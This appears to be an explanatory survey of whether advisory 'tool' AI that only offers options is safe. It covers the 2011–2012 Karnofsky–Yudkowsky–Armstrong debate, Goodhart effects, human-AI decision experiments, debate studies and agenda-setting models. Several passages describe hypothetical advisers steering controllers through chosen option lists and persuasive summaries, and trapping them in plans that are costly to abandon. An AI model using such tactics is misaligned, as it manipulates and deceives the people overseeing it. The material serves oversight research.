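# Safety of advisory AI systems that only offer options to human controllers

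## What is an advisory AI, and why expect it to be safe?

An advisory AI, or adviser, is an AI system whose only output is advice. Someone gives it a problem, and it searches through possible courses of action and presents a few, usually with a prediction of each one's outcome. People then decide whether to follow, alter or ignore the advice, and they carry out any action themselves. An agent, by contrast, carries out the actions it selects.

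Interest in advisory AI grew out of a worry that a system that plans better than people do, and acts on its plans, could cause irreversible damage if its aims or its picture of the world were slightly wrong. A system that plans but does not act seems to offer most of the benefit at much less risk. Debate over this proposal took shape in 2011 and 2012. The proposal's main advocate was Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organisation that hoped to work out how to give a powerful agent safe goals. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected the easier course of building a system that does not act at all.

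### From question to feedback

Imagine a city of 300,000 people at the mouth of a tidal river. Homes in the low-lying districts flood about once in twenty years. The council has 500 million to spend on protection and asks an adviser for plans. The council's flood committee is the controller, meaning the person or group who reads the options, chooses one, and has it carried out.

The committee begins by stating what it wants, which is the least flood damage over the next fifty years, and what it will not accept, such as spending above the budget. The adviser then combines walls, barriers, pumps, reservoirs and building rules into candidate plans, perhaps several hundred thousand of them, far more than an engineering firm could draw up. It predicts what would happen to the city under each plan and turns that prediction into a score. It uses the scores to choose the option list, the few plans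 that the committee will see. Each option comes with a summary in plain language, because most councillors could not interpret the raw output of a flood model.

| Option | Cost (millions) | Predicted yearly chance of flooded homes | Main drawback in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal barrier at the river mouth | 480 | 0.3% | Ten years to build; needs skilled operators |
| Buy out the lowest streets and turn them into parkland | 390 | 0.8% | 2,100 residents must move |
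| Higher river walls | 310 | 1.0% | Cuts the old town off from the water |
| Flood storage upstream | 260 | 1.5% | Takes the land of forty farms |

The AI's part ends here. The committee picks a plan, asks again with a new constraint, or drops the matter. If it picks a plan, engineers, contractors and city staff build it. When the river later rises, the defences hold or fail, and somebody compares the result with the forecast. This feedback can shape the committee's next question, and the developer may use it to retrain the AI.

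The human committee chooses late in this sequence, after the adviser has discarded all but four of several hundred thousand plans. Feedback on a tidal barrier may then take decades to arrive.

### Karnofsky's tool and his pseudocode

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, described two programs that each use an existing set of data to calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The first, an agent, then executes that action. The second, a tool, instead tells a person what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also scored well. Karnofsky argued that most software already separates calculating from executing, so a programmer who can build the agent can usually build the tool by changing what happens after the calculation. LessWrong, the forum where he published the post, credits him with coining the term "tool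 AI" for the second kind of program.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The software is far better than its user at planning routes, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought nearly every program he knew worked this way. Even Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each instead of speaking one.

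He had sketched such a program a year earlier, while corresponding with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and Skype co-founder who supported the Singularity Institute's work. The first sketch in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had two lines, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. An email of 18 May gave a fuller version, which would work as follows for the flood committee.

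- `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` The program reads the request and builds a scoring rule from it. Karnofsky supposed that it would understand what the speaker wants about as well as a person would. Here the rule gives high marks to low flood damage within the budget.
- `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {` A loop begins. The program will go through a fixed list of possible actions, one at a time.
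- `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` For the action in hand, say the tidal barrier, the program predicts what would follow. It works from a fixed body of data, larger than any human could process.
- `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` The scoring rule turns that predicted outcome into a number.
- `if ($utility > $leading_utility) { $leading_utility = $utility; $leading_action = $action; }` If the number beats the best so far, the program stores the new score and the action that earned it. The loop then moves to the next action until the list runs out.
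- `report($leading_action);` The program displays the winner. Karnofsky had in mind an interface like that of Google Maps, which would break the action into parts and show predictions for different dates and under different assumptions.

Replacing `report` with `execute` in the last line turns the adviser into an agent. The sketch keeps only one winner. To produce a list of options, it would also have to store the runners-up, a small change that the 2012 description includes.

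Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him, and observed that only `prediction_function` had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. Tallinn named that function, because a predictor good enough to forecast the effects of any action would have to contain most of what makes a general intelligence powerful. He later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. He also pointed out that a short "master" loop could undo the advisory arrangement by repeatedly querying the predictor for the best next move and carrying it out. Karnofsky granted that such a loop would probably work.

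Tallinn and Karnofsky never resolved their disagreement, but they did identify what it was about. Tallinn understood Karnofsky to be at least 99 percent confident that three things would all hold: the first artificial general intelligence (a system better than people at every intellectual task) would be a program of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to make a more dangerous one. Karnofsky said that was not exactly his position but perhaps close enough. Tallinn himself put the probability of all three below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent once he counted further evidence. Neither figure came from a calculation. Much of the disagreement was about what people would build and how they would use it, and only part of it was about whether a program that merely reports is safe.

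### Tools, oracles and agents that ask permission

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. By that definition, an adviser is an oracle that people ask for plans. In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he thought of his Google Maps program as a form of oracle, but in 2012 he resisted the label. The oracles he had read about were either agents with their own aims, which humans tried to keep locked in a box, or systems with an elaborately designed wish to be helpful. His tool was supposed to have no wishes. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of a paper on oracle AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute both replied to him in 2012. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

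The dispute over names reflects a real difference, since an oracle is defined by its output, while Karnofsky's definition of a tool also covers how the system works internally. Two systems could give the flood committee the same table of four plans, with the same costs and percentages, even though one ranked the plans by the committee's criteria and the other picked them to steer the committee toward a particular choice. Nobody could tell the systems apart from the table. The word "adviser" refers only to the output, so it leaves open whether the system is a tool in Karnofsky's full sense.

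Tallinn relayed a classification from a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then writing, which distinguishes oracles from two kinds of agent: "genies", which fulfil particular wishes, and "sovereigns", which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. *45 Thoughts About Agents* uses the word "agent" more strictly. It counts a system as an agent only to the extent that it can pursue a goal robustly when something unforeseen happens, and treats a program that follows a script as something less. That usage suits a discussion of capability, but for safety it matters more whether the system or a human carries out the actions, because a script that opens a sluice gate at the wrong moment causes the same flood as a clever agent that does so.

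An AI system that asks permission before each step is still an agent, even though humans can veto its actions as they can an adviser's proposals. Suppose the city gave such a system access to its procurement accounts and its pumps. The system would choose a plan, then ask the committee to approve each action, such as issuing a tender or closing a gate. The committee could refuse, but it would have no rival plans to compare, and a series of sensible-looking steps need not reveal where the plan leads. The system would also already have the means to act. Only a software setting would stop it from acting without approval, and somebody could switch that setting off. An adviser would have no access to the accounts and controls unless the committee first granted it.

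The boundary between an adviser and an agent is still a matter of degree. An agent that lays out its entire plan, shows the alternatives and leaves the building work to contractors is effectively an adviser. Karnofsky's tool could take a small, pre-approved set of safe actions to gather data, such as querying a search service, and would propose anything beyond that to its users. He suggested that people could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. An adviser that runs on these terms for long enough will gradually acquire some of an agent's powers.

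### The case for safety

There are five reasons to expect an adviser to be safer than an agent of equal ability. Two are properties of the machine, which has no means of acting and no lasting goal. The other three depend on the people who read its output.

An adviser can only put words and figures on a screen, so every harm has to pass through a human decision. Its advice could include a plan to take over computers, rewrite its own code or build another AI, as Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed, but a program that ends in `report` would not carry the plan out. This argument assumes that the calculation itself has no side effects and that nobody connects the output to something that acts on it. Tallinn doubted the first assumption and asked what would stop a very powerful system from seizing extra resources when given a really hard problem. Karnofsky answered that comparing actions requires estimating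 their consequences without performing them, which people do whenever they think ahead, and that this is ordinary computation.

Human controllers can also veto an adviser's plans by doing nothing, whereas stopping an agent requires somebody to notice what it is doing and intervene in time, possibly against resistance. If the flood committee distrusts all four plans, it can reject them and the city stays as it was. This default puts the committee in a strong position even though it is the weaker party. The argument assumes that members form their own judgement before they accept a plan, and that refusing is a realistic option for them. The machine cannot prevent a refusal, but refusing leaves the old flood risk in place.

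A list of options lets the committee compare alternatives instead of having to trust a single recommendation. The committee may care about the old town's view of the river but have forgotten to say so. When it sees that the walls would block the view and the barrier would not, it can take the view into account even though the scoring rule left it out. Karnofsky thought that an AI in tool mode would also show people its reasoning and predictions transparently, so that they could question the figures and try other assumptions. For the comparison to be useful, the list has to represent fairly what the search found, and the summaries have to be true and understandable to their readers.

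Karnofsky seems to have been swayed most by the risk of mistakes. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when no feedback corrects them along the way. He imagined the Singularity Institute switching on an agent whose goals it believed to be safe, backed by a formal argument that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90 percent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. An agent with a flawed goal or model of the world acts on the flaw directly. In an adviser, the same flaw first appears as a bad suggestion, and people can discard it, rephrase the question or try the idea on a small scale. This assumes that people notice errors before they make an irreversible commitment. If the barrier's true yearly chance of flooded homes is 2 percent, somebody has to suspect the table's figure of 0.3 before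 the city pours the concrete.

The last reason to expect safety is that the program has no lasting goal. The program in the pseudocode builds its scoring rule from the request, runs the loop, reports and stops. Nothing carries over to the next request, and the program is not scored on whether anyone follows the report. Google Maps gains nothing when a driver takes the suggested road, so it has no incentive to trick him into taking it. Karnofsky called it a category error to say that such a program wants anything. On this view, an adviser can misunderstand a question and so rank a poor option first, but it will not try to deceive. This argument assumes that a real system is structured like the pseudocode, with one step that rates actions and a separate step that reports the ratings, and that neither step has been shaped by its effect on the reader. Tallinn suspected that a system might have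 goals that nobody wrote into it. For instance, an oracle might in effect maximise the probability that its answers turn out true.

If all five hold, an adviser can cause harm only if a bad option gets onto the list, it looks good there, and people who were free to reject it approve it. An adviser therefore has far fewer ways to cause harm than an agent does.

Even so, in 2011 Karnofsky described such a system as enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, including superweapons. He expected it to be safe in the hands of people with good intentions, and he gave particular weight to their willingness to accept checks from others. The five-part case therefore covers only the risks from the machine's own errors and aims, not those from the controller's.

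### Karnofsky's later view

Karnofsky changed his mind on a narrower point than people sometimes suppose. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had once considered the tool-agent distinction a strong candidate explanation for why so few AI experts worried about the institute's arguments. After getting to know the field better, he concluded that the experts did not have this rebuttal in mind and that most of them had not engaged with the question. This removed a reason to think specialists gave weight to the distinction, but it has little bearing on whether the distinction is sound.

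His technical reasons, which bear on it more directly, appear in a longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he had co-founded. By then two methods dominated the field: deep learning, in which a large network learns from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He wrote that an effective agent may be much easier and faster to build with reinforcement learning than an effective tool. Both methods also make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its results. He had known of these possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still saw some potential in the tool approach but now thought it more likely to prove infeasible.

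Karnofsky lost confidence that anyone would manage to build a true tool, but he did not conclude that one would be dangerous. The loss of transparency still weakens the case for safety, because the visible alternatives were reassuring in part when people also expected to see the system's reasoning. And if builders cannot separate scoring from reporting inside a trained network, they need evidence other than the source code to support the claim that the adviser has no goal of its own.

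### Advice and action in current use

Current products range from advisers to agents, often on the same underlying model. A chatbot that explains how to treat a damp wall is an adviser, because the user decides whether to act on the answer. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes as a scripted system, draws up a research plan and carries it out itself, but it still returns only a report. Coding agents edit files and run programs, with or without a pause for approval. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum discussion held eleven years after the prediction, one participant judged that AI had become surprisingly general while remaining "extremely non-agentic", and another expected agents to arrive by default unless developers coordinated to avoid them. The second view has held up better. Some scholars still defend the tool as an ideal.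 Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that AI should remain firmly under human control and serve purposes that people set. Karnofsky himself, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, has since joined Anthropic, whose Claude models work both as chat assistants and as agents.

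## Can people tell a good option from a bad one?

The veto and the list of options protect the flood committee only if its members can tell good plans from bad ones. In their 2012 replies to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Armstrong both doubted that people could do this once an adviser planned much better than they did. They were writing about hypothetical machines, but researchers have since tested how well people judge the output of real ones.

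### Yudkowsky's four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's program looked simple because short function names stood in for unsolved problems. He said the program would have to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict an action's effects, search for plans, and explain the result. Karnofsky and Tallinn had argued mostly about prediction. Yudkowsky replied that the other three tasks needed just as much care, and that building them safely would take the same specialists as building a safe agent.

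He objected to the search because the pseudocode loops through every possible action, which no program can do for an open-ended problem. Practical planners such as Google Maps use shortcuts to reach a good answer quickly without checking every option, so the answer depends on the shortcuts as well as on the scoring rule. The flood committee's four plans are therefore the best of those that were easy for the adviser to generate. If its search starts from existing engineering designs, it may never reach a plan that uses neither walls nor pumps.

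Yudkowsky was also worried about the last line of the pseudocode, `report`. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of move sequences with a numerical rating at the end of each. A player could not check the move by reading the tree. Yudkowsky's other example was a planning oracle that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Chemists who ask why it works might be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

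Karnofsky answered in the comments that software developers had often made complicated programs understandable by building good displays. The two men disagreed about the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. Yudkowsky pointed out that the entry blended 107 algorithms, so its predictions would be hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good tools for seeing why it made them, but neither man had looked into it.

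The protein example is weaker than it seems, because a laboratory can make the protein and test it without understanding the prediction. Similarly, a chess player can try Deep Blue's move in a practice game. People can often test an option instead of relying on an explanation if the test is cheap, quick and reversible, but they cannot test a tidal barrier this way.

Yudkowsky argued that an obvious fix, requiring plans that people can understand, is not enough. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will soon die and that nothing can prevent it, and rates this forecast as 99.999 percent reliable. The patient understands the answer, despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true.

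The fatal message would come only from a program that rates possible answers by what happens after somebody reads them. Karnofsky's program rates treatments and then prints the one with the highest rating, so its ratings would not favor the fatal message. The example is an objection to one way of building an adviser, and it leaves open whether a trained system would end up working that way. It does show that accuracy and clarity are not enough to make advice safe. Yudkowsky also described the reverse failure, in which a program rated only on how well things turn out for the user gives a false answer because it leads to a better result.

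### Armstrong on summaries

Armstrong considered an adviser that people have asked to prevent human suffering. He expected it to list many pages of ways to kill or lobotomise everyone, with the acceptable plans far down or missing, rather than offer an easy choice between killing everybody and curing every disease. He granted that such a list would still be useful, because people would see that the system had misunderstood them and could correct it. But this works only when the failure is obvious. A committee looking at four respectable flood plans has no sign that a better one was ranked sixtieth and left out.

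Armstrong also pointed out that the steps of a complex plan, such as running a certain program, funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, would not reveal its purpose. People would have to judge the plan by its summary, so their safety would depend on the rule that the system uses to write summaries. He thought that getting this rule right was nearly the whole problem, and as hard as getting an agent's goals right. If the rule favoured summaries that people would later agree were good, for example, the system could describe a plan to kill everyone as a cure for everyone, as long as the plan also included a way to secure that agreement.

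Asking for several summaries and choosing the best would not help either, because people would not know what plan the summaries described. Armstrong could suggest only training the system on small problems with known answers and spot-checking the large ones, which he considered weak protection. These measures protect better for flood plans than for plans to remake the world, because the city's engineers can inspect the calculations behind one option and redo them.

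Armstrong's last main argument concerned plans that people would abandon halfway. He imagined a plan that begins by killing a series of named people. An agent could start on it at once, but an adviser would gain nothing by proposing it, because people would become suspicious after the second death and stop before the plan reached its goal. A search for plans that will succeed when people carry them out therefore excludes the ones they would halt. It keeps the plans they will be glad to finish, along with any whose harm appears too late for them to stop.

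In the flood example, suppose the adviser predicts that residents will block the buy-out after 600 of the 2,100 have moved, so it gives that plan a lower score. The barrier scores better, partly because the city must commit most of the money in the first two years and can't back out. Including people's future decisions in the forecast is enough to cause this bias, even if the adviser isn't designed to trap the committee. If the adviser assumed that the city would complete every plan, the bias would disappear, but its forecasts would be wrong for any plan the city was likely to drop.

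By the same argument, advisers have a real advantage, because human controllers would reject plans that are obviously monstrous from the first step. Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent.

### Did the critics assume a scheming machine?

Several commenters thought Armstrong had assumed his conclusion by imagining a machine whose reasoning nobody could follow and then giving it intentions. One noted that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read. Another mentioned spam filters, in which the weight of an individual word may mean little, but the method for combining the weights is easy to understand. A third answered that, apart from a few simple techniques, most machine learning was already harder to understand than that.

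The exchange about intentions was more useful, because it ended with the specific question of what a plan's score measures. One participant objected, as Karnofsky had, that a tool only reports which plans score highest. Another replied that the force of this objection depends on what goes into the score. If the score includes how people will respond to seeing the plan, the search favours plans and descriptions that sway people, but most of Armstrong's fears about seductive plans are unfounded if it covers only what the plan would do once carried out.

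The critics were right about readability, as Karnofsky later accepted. It is still unclear whether such systems have goals concerning their readers. But even when an adviser has no goals, picking the best-looking of many options can lead people to misjudge them.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Let V be a plan's true value and X the error a judge makes in estimating it. The judge sees only the apparent value, U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average plan is then worth 0, and the errors vary as much as the plans' true values. The judge has no bias, because errors in either direction are equally likely.

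A judge who picks the plan with the highest U tends to overestimate its value. The variances of V and X add up to 2, so U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning plan looks worth about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. V and X contribute equally to the spread of U, so a plan that looks worth u is on average worth u/2. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.8, and the rest of its apparent value is error.

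| Plans compared | Winner's apparent value | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Under these assumptions, a wider search still finds better plans, but the gap between the chosen plan's apparent and real value grows from 1.8 with 100 candidates to 2.7 with 10,000. Poorer judgement widens this gap and leads to worse choices. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of 100 plans appears to be worth 5.6 but is really worth 1.1.

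*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Its example is a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The standard correction is to shrink each estimate toward the average, which here means halving it. This makes the forecast unbiased, but the same plan still ranks first because the correction adds no information about any of the plans. The correction also requires knowing how large the errors are, which is often impractical to calculate.

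The effect also matters for spot checks, because engineers who audit plans drawn at random from the several hundred thousand will find the typical error. The four plans on the list are the ones to audit, since they have larger errors that make them look better than they are.

People can repair some of the damage through their choices, depending on where they get their information. Suppose the adviser rates four plans equally. Under the same assumptions, the plans' true values still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A perfect judge choosing among them would gain about 0.7 on average compared with picking at random. People who judge as poorly as the adviser, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, would gain about 0.4. People who know only what is in the adviser's summaries would gain nothing.

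All this assumes that very large errors almost never happen. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are rare but not negligible, a wider search can make the result worse. As a crude example, suppose that one plan in a thousand contains a fault in the flood model that adds 20 to its apparent value. Among 100 plans, the chance that any has the fault is about one in ten, so the winner is usually sound. Among 10,000 plans, about ten will have the fault, and faulty plans will almost certainly fill all four places on the list. The winner will appear to be worth about 22 but will actually be worth about 1.1, less than the 1.8 from a search of 100 sound plans. Comparing the four will not expose the fault, though an engineer might wonder why they all scored so far above the other plans.

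Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered plans whose apparent value exceeds a threshold and proved how their expected true value changes as the threshold increases indefinitely. If the error in apparent value has a heavy enough tail compared with the true value, the expected true value falls back to that of an average plan. If the error has a very light tail, as a normal distribution does, and true value has no upper bound, the expected true value rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which errors that follow a power law can make the measure negatively correlated with the goal.

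Both threshold results assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. They also tested two open-source models that score chatbot answers and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. This doesn't establish how errors in flood forecasts are distributed. Plans that depart furthest from past experience are probably both the most valuable and the hardest to predict, and the theorems don't cover that kind of dependence.

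### How well people decide with AI advice

Experiments on AI advice usually compare how people alone, the AI alone, and people who see the AI's answer perform on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. More than 95 percent of the systems were advisory, meaning that a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

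People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options, that shortfall was 0.27. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

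Two tasks from one experiment show this pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI alone 73 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, so people overruled good advice more often than they caught bad advice. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer. If so, people are least able to judge advice on tasks where the AI most outperforms them, which is also where an advanced adviser would be most attractive.

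Most of the systems in those experiments were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People assisted by AI again outperformed people working alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations did better in experiments that divided the work between person and AI. They also did better relative to people alone when the AI explained itself, although explanations had made no measurable difference in the 2024 analysis. These associations do not establish causes, and the results varied enormously between experiments. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits.

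A committee that lowers average accuracy might still be worth having, because a safety check needs to catch the few options that would do serious damage, and the meta-analyses measure only overall performance. For example, reviewers who wrongly overrule an AI many times and correctly overrule it once look bad on average, but the city would still want them if that one decision prevented a flood barrier from collapsing.

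In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking with it. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident even in the false ones.

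Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who conversed with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The data were consistent with participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but as models learn more, it becomes deference to the model.

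Few experiments have tested option lists directly. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they contained a wildfire by choosing which burning square to tackle next. An AI scored every square, and players chose among only those that scored close enough to the best. People with the narrowed list did about 30 percent better than people alone and just over 2 percent better than the AI alone, even though the AI was a much stronger player than the people.

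This is the best experimental support for the advisory design, because people improved the results of a machine that was better at the game than they were. Two features of the game helped. Players could not choose outside the list, so they could not reject good advice in favour of a bad idea of their own. An algorithm also tuned the length of the list using the results of many games. A city choosing a flood barrier could not tune the number of options this way, because it cannot repeat the decision thousands of times.

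In a different experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024) varied the number of actions that participants could select. They made more accurate decisions when the AI left them one action than when it left several, and accuracy differed little between two, four and six actions. Whether people improve on the adviser's top-scored option probably depends on whether they know something that its scores leave out, as in the earlier calculation.

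Two further results fit that explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared advisers that were each correct 66 percent of the time, and people gained more from those whose stated confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than letting people see the AI's advice first. For the flood committee, that would mean having the engineers rate the plans before they see the adviser's percentages.

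### When checking is easier than finding

The main answer to Yudkowsky and Armstrong is that people can often check a solution they could never have found. In an example from Yudkowsky's own discussion, computer scientists worked for decades before they had a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Anyone can check one of its solutions by making the moves. Checking that no shorter solution exists is far harder, so even here people can confirm that an option works without knowing whether it is the best.

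Some claims in the flood table are easier to check than others. Contractors can check the barrier's cost by bidding for the work, and a clerk can count the homes in the lowest streets. Nobody can check the flood risk by waiting, because even fifty years without a flood would not settle it. The city would have an 86 percent chance of such a run if the table's figure of 0.3 percent a year is right, and still a 36 percent chance if the true figure were 2 percent. Engineers would have to check the parts of the forecast, such as the rainfall records and the model of the estuary, and they might want a second AI for this work.

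AI critics can find flaws that specialists miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals. One said an AI had raised a major issue that none of the human reviewers had. Another found the AI reviews very good on technical matters, but said the human reviews made points that come only from years of experience. These are individual remarks, so we can't tell from them how often AI reviewers catch what specialists miss.

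*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger AI's solutions to programming and logic problems with known answers. The stronger AI proposed a solution, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

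Two conditions seemed to explain the split. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two failed pairs, the judges did less checking after a critic had spoken and summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so one independent critique may be enough.

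Programs suit this method because a critic can point to a specific input on which the code fails, and the judge can work through it. A critic of the barrier plan might find an arithmetic slip just as easily, but it could not point to a future storm in which the plan fails. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to subjects without such tests. They also cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. In another study they cite, every supervision method tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

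Debate extends criticism by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Its proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a conversation with a single AI consultant. The consultant especially harmed the judgment of people who began with mainstream scientific beliefs, whose accuracy dropped from 65.5 to 52.6 percent when it argued against those beliefs.

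*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test, with 507 people across five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

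Those figures support debate, with reservations. Guessing would score 50 percent, so a good part of the rise came from people giving up a false belief, and their final accuracy was only a little better than chance. The consultant was also a harsher test than most real advisers, because the experimenters assigned it the false statement half the time. Groups did better. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. People gained nothing further from discussing the question after reading the debate.

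Replacing the human judges with AI ones did not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels that mixed different models, they gave in more often when they were wrong.

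The human participants had some idea of when they were right, which a cautious controller could use. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements made after the debate with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all judgements. A committee that acted only when it was that confident would decide little more than a quarter of the questions put to it, and would still get one in four of those wrong.

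## How far can an adviser steer a decision by choosing what to show?

An adviser that preferred a particular outcome could do more damage than one that only makes mistakes. It chooses which plans the flood committee compares and what evidence the committee sees about them, so it could steer the decision without lying. Officials and experts are often in the same position, and economists were modelling it long before AI advisers existed. Their models take the adviser's preference as given and cover a single decision, so they leave open whether training would produce such a preference and how influence builds up over repeated use.

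### Choosing the options

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a public body that alone decides what to put to a vote, such as a school authority proposing its budget. Voters can only accept the proposal or reject it and get a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal called the proposer the agenda setter and assumed that it wants to spend as much as possible. They noted that its motive could be sincere, since a school superintendent may believe that more schooling is good for the town.

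Suppose the flood committee has to decide how much of the riverfront to wall off. Walls now cover 10 percent. The committee's ideal is 40 percent, and it dislikes exceeding that figure as much as falling short by the same amount. The adviser wants as much wall as possible and offers a single plan. Rejecting the plan would leave the committee 30 points from its ideal, so it will accept anything up to 70 percent. At exactly 70 it is indifferent and, by Romer and Rosenthal's convention, votes yes. The adviser therefore proposes 70. Although the committee had a veto and voted sensibly, by its own standards it is no better off than if it had never asked.

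| Walls today | Rival plan on the list | Most wall the committee will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 80% |
| 10% | None | 70% |
| 25% | None | 55% |
| 10% | 25% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 40% | None | 40% |

With no rival plan, the limit is 80 minus the present percentage, so it rises by one point for every point the status quo worsens. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that, in majority votes, when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it further never reduces the spending that voters approve and usually raises it. They concluded that voters may do better if the authority can levy some tax without asking them, because it can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all. In Oregon, a school district's fallback grew by 6 percent a year from a base tied to its spending in 1916, so some districts faced a much worse fallback than others. By the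 same logic, a city that has just flooded is easier to steer than one with tolerable defences, even though both committees have the same right to refuse.

A rival plan limits the adviser just as a better status quo does, because the committee will accept the adviser's plan only if it is at least as close to the committee's ideal as the rival plan is. But a longer list doesn't protect the committee if the adviser writes all of it. The adviser could offer walls along 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the riverfront, and the committee would choose 70 percent, the option closest to its ideal.

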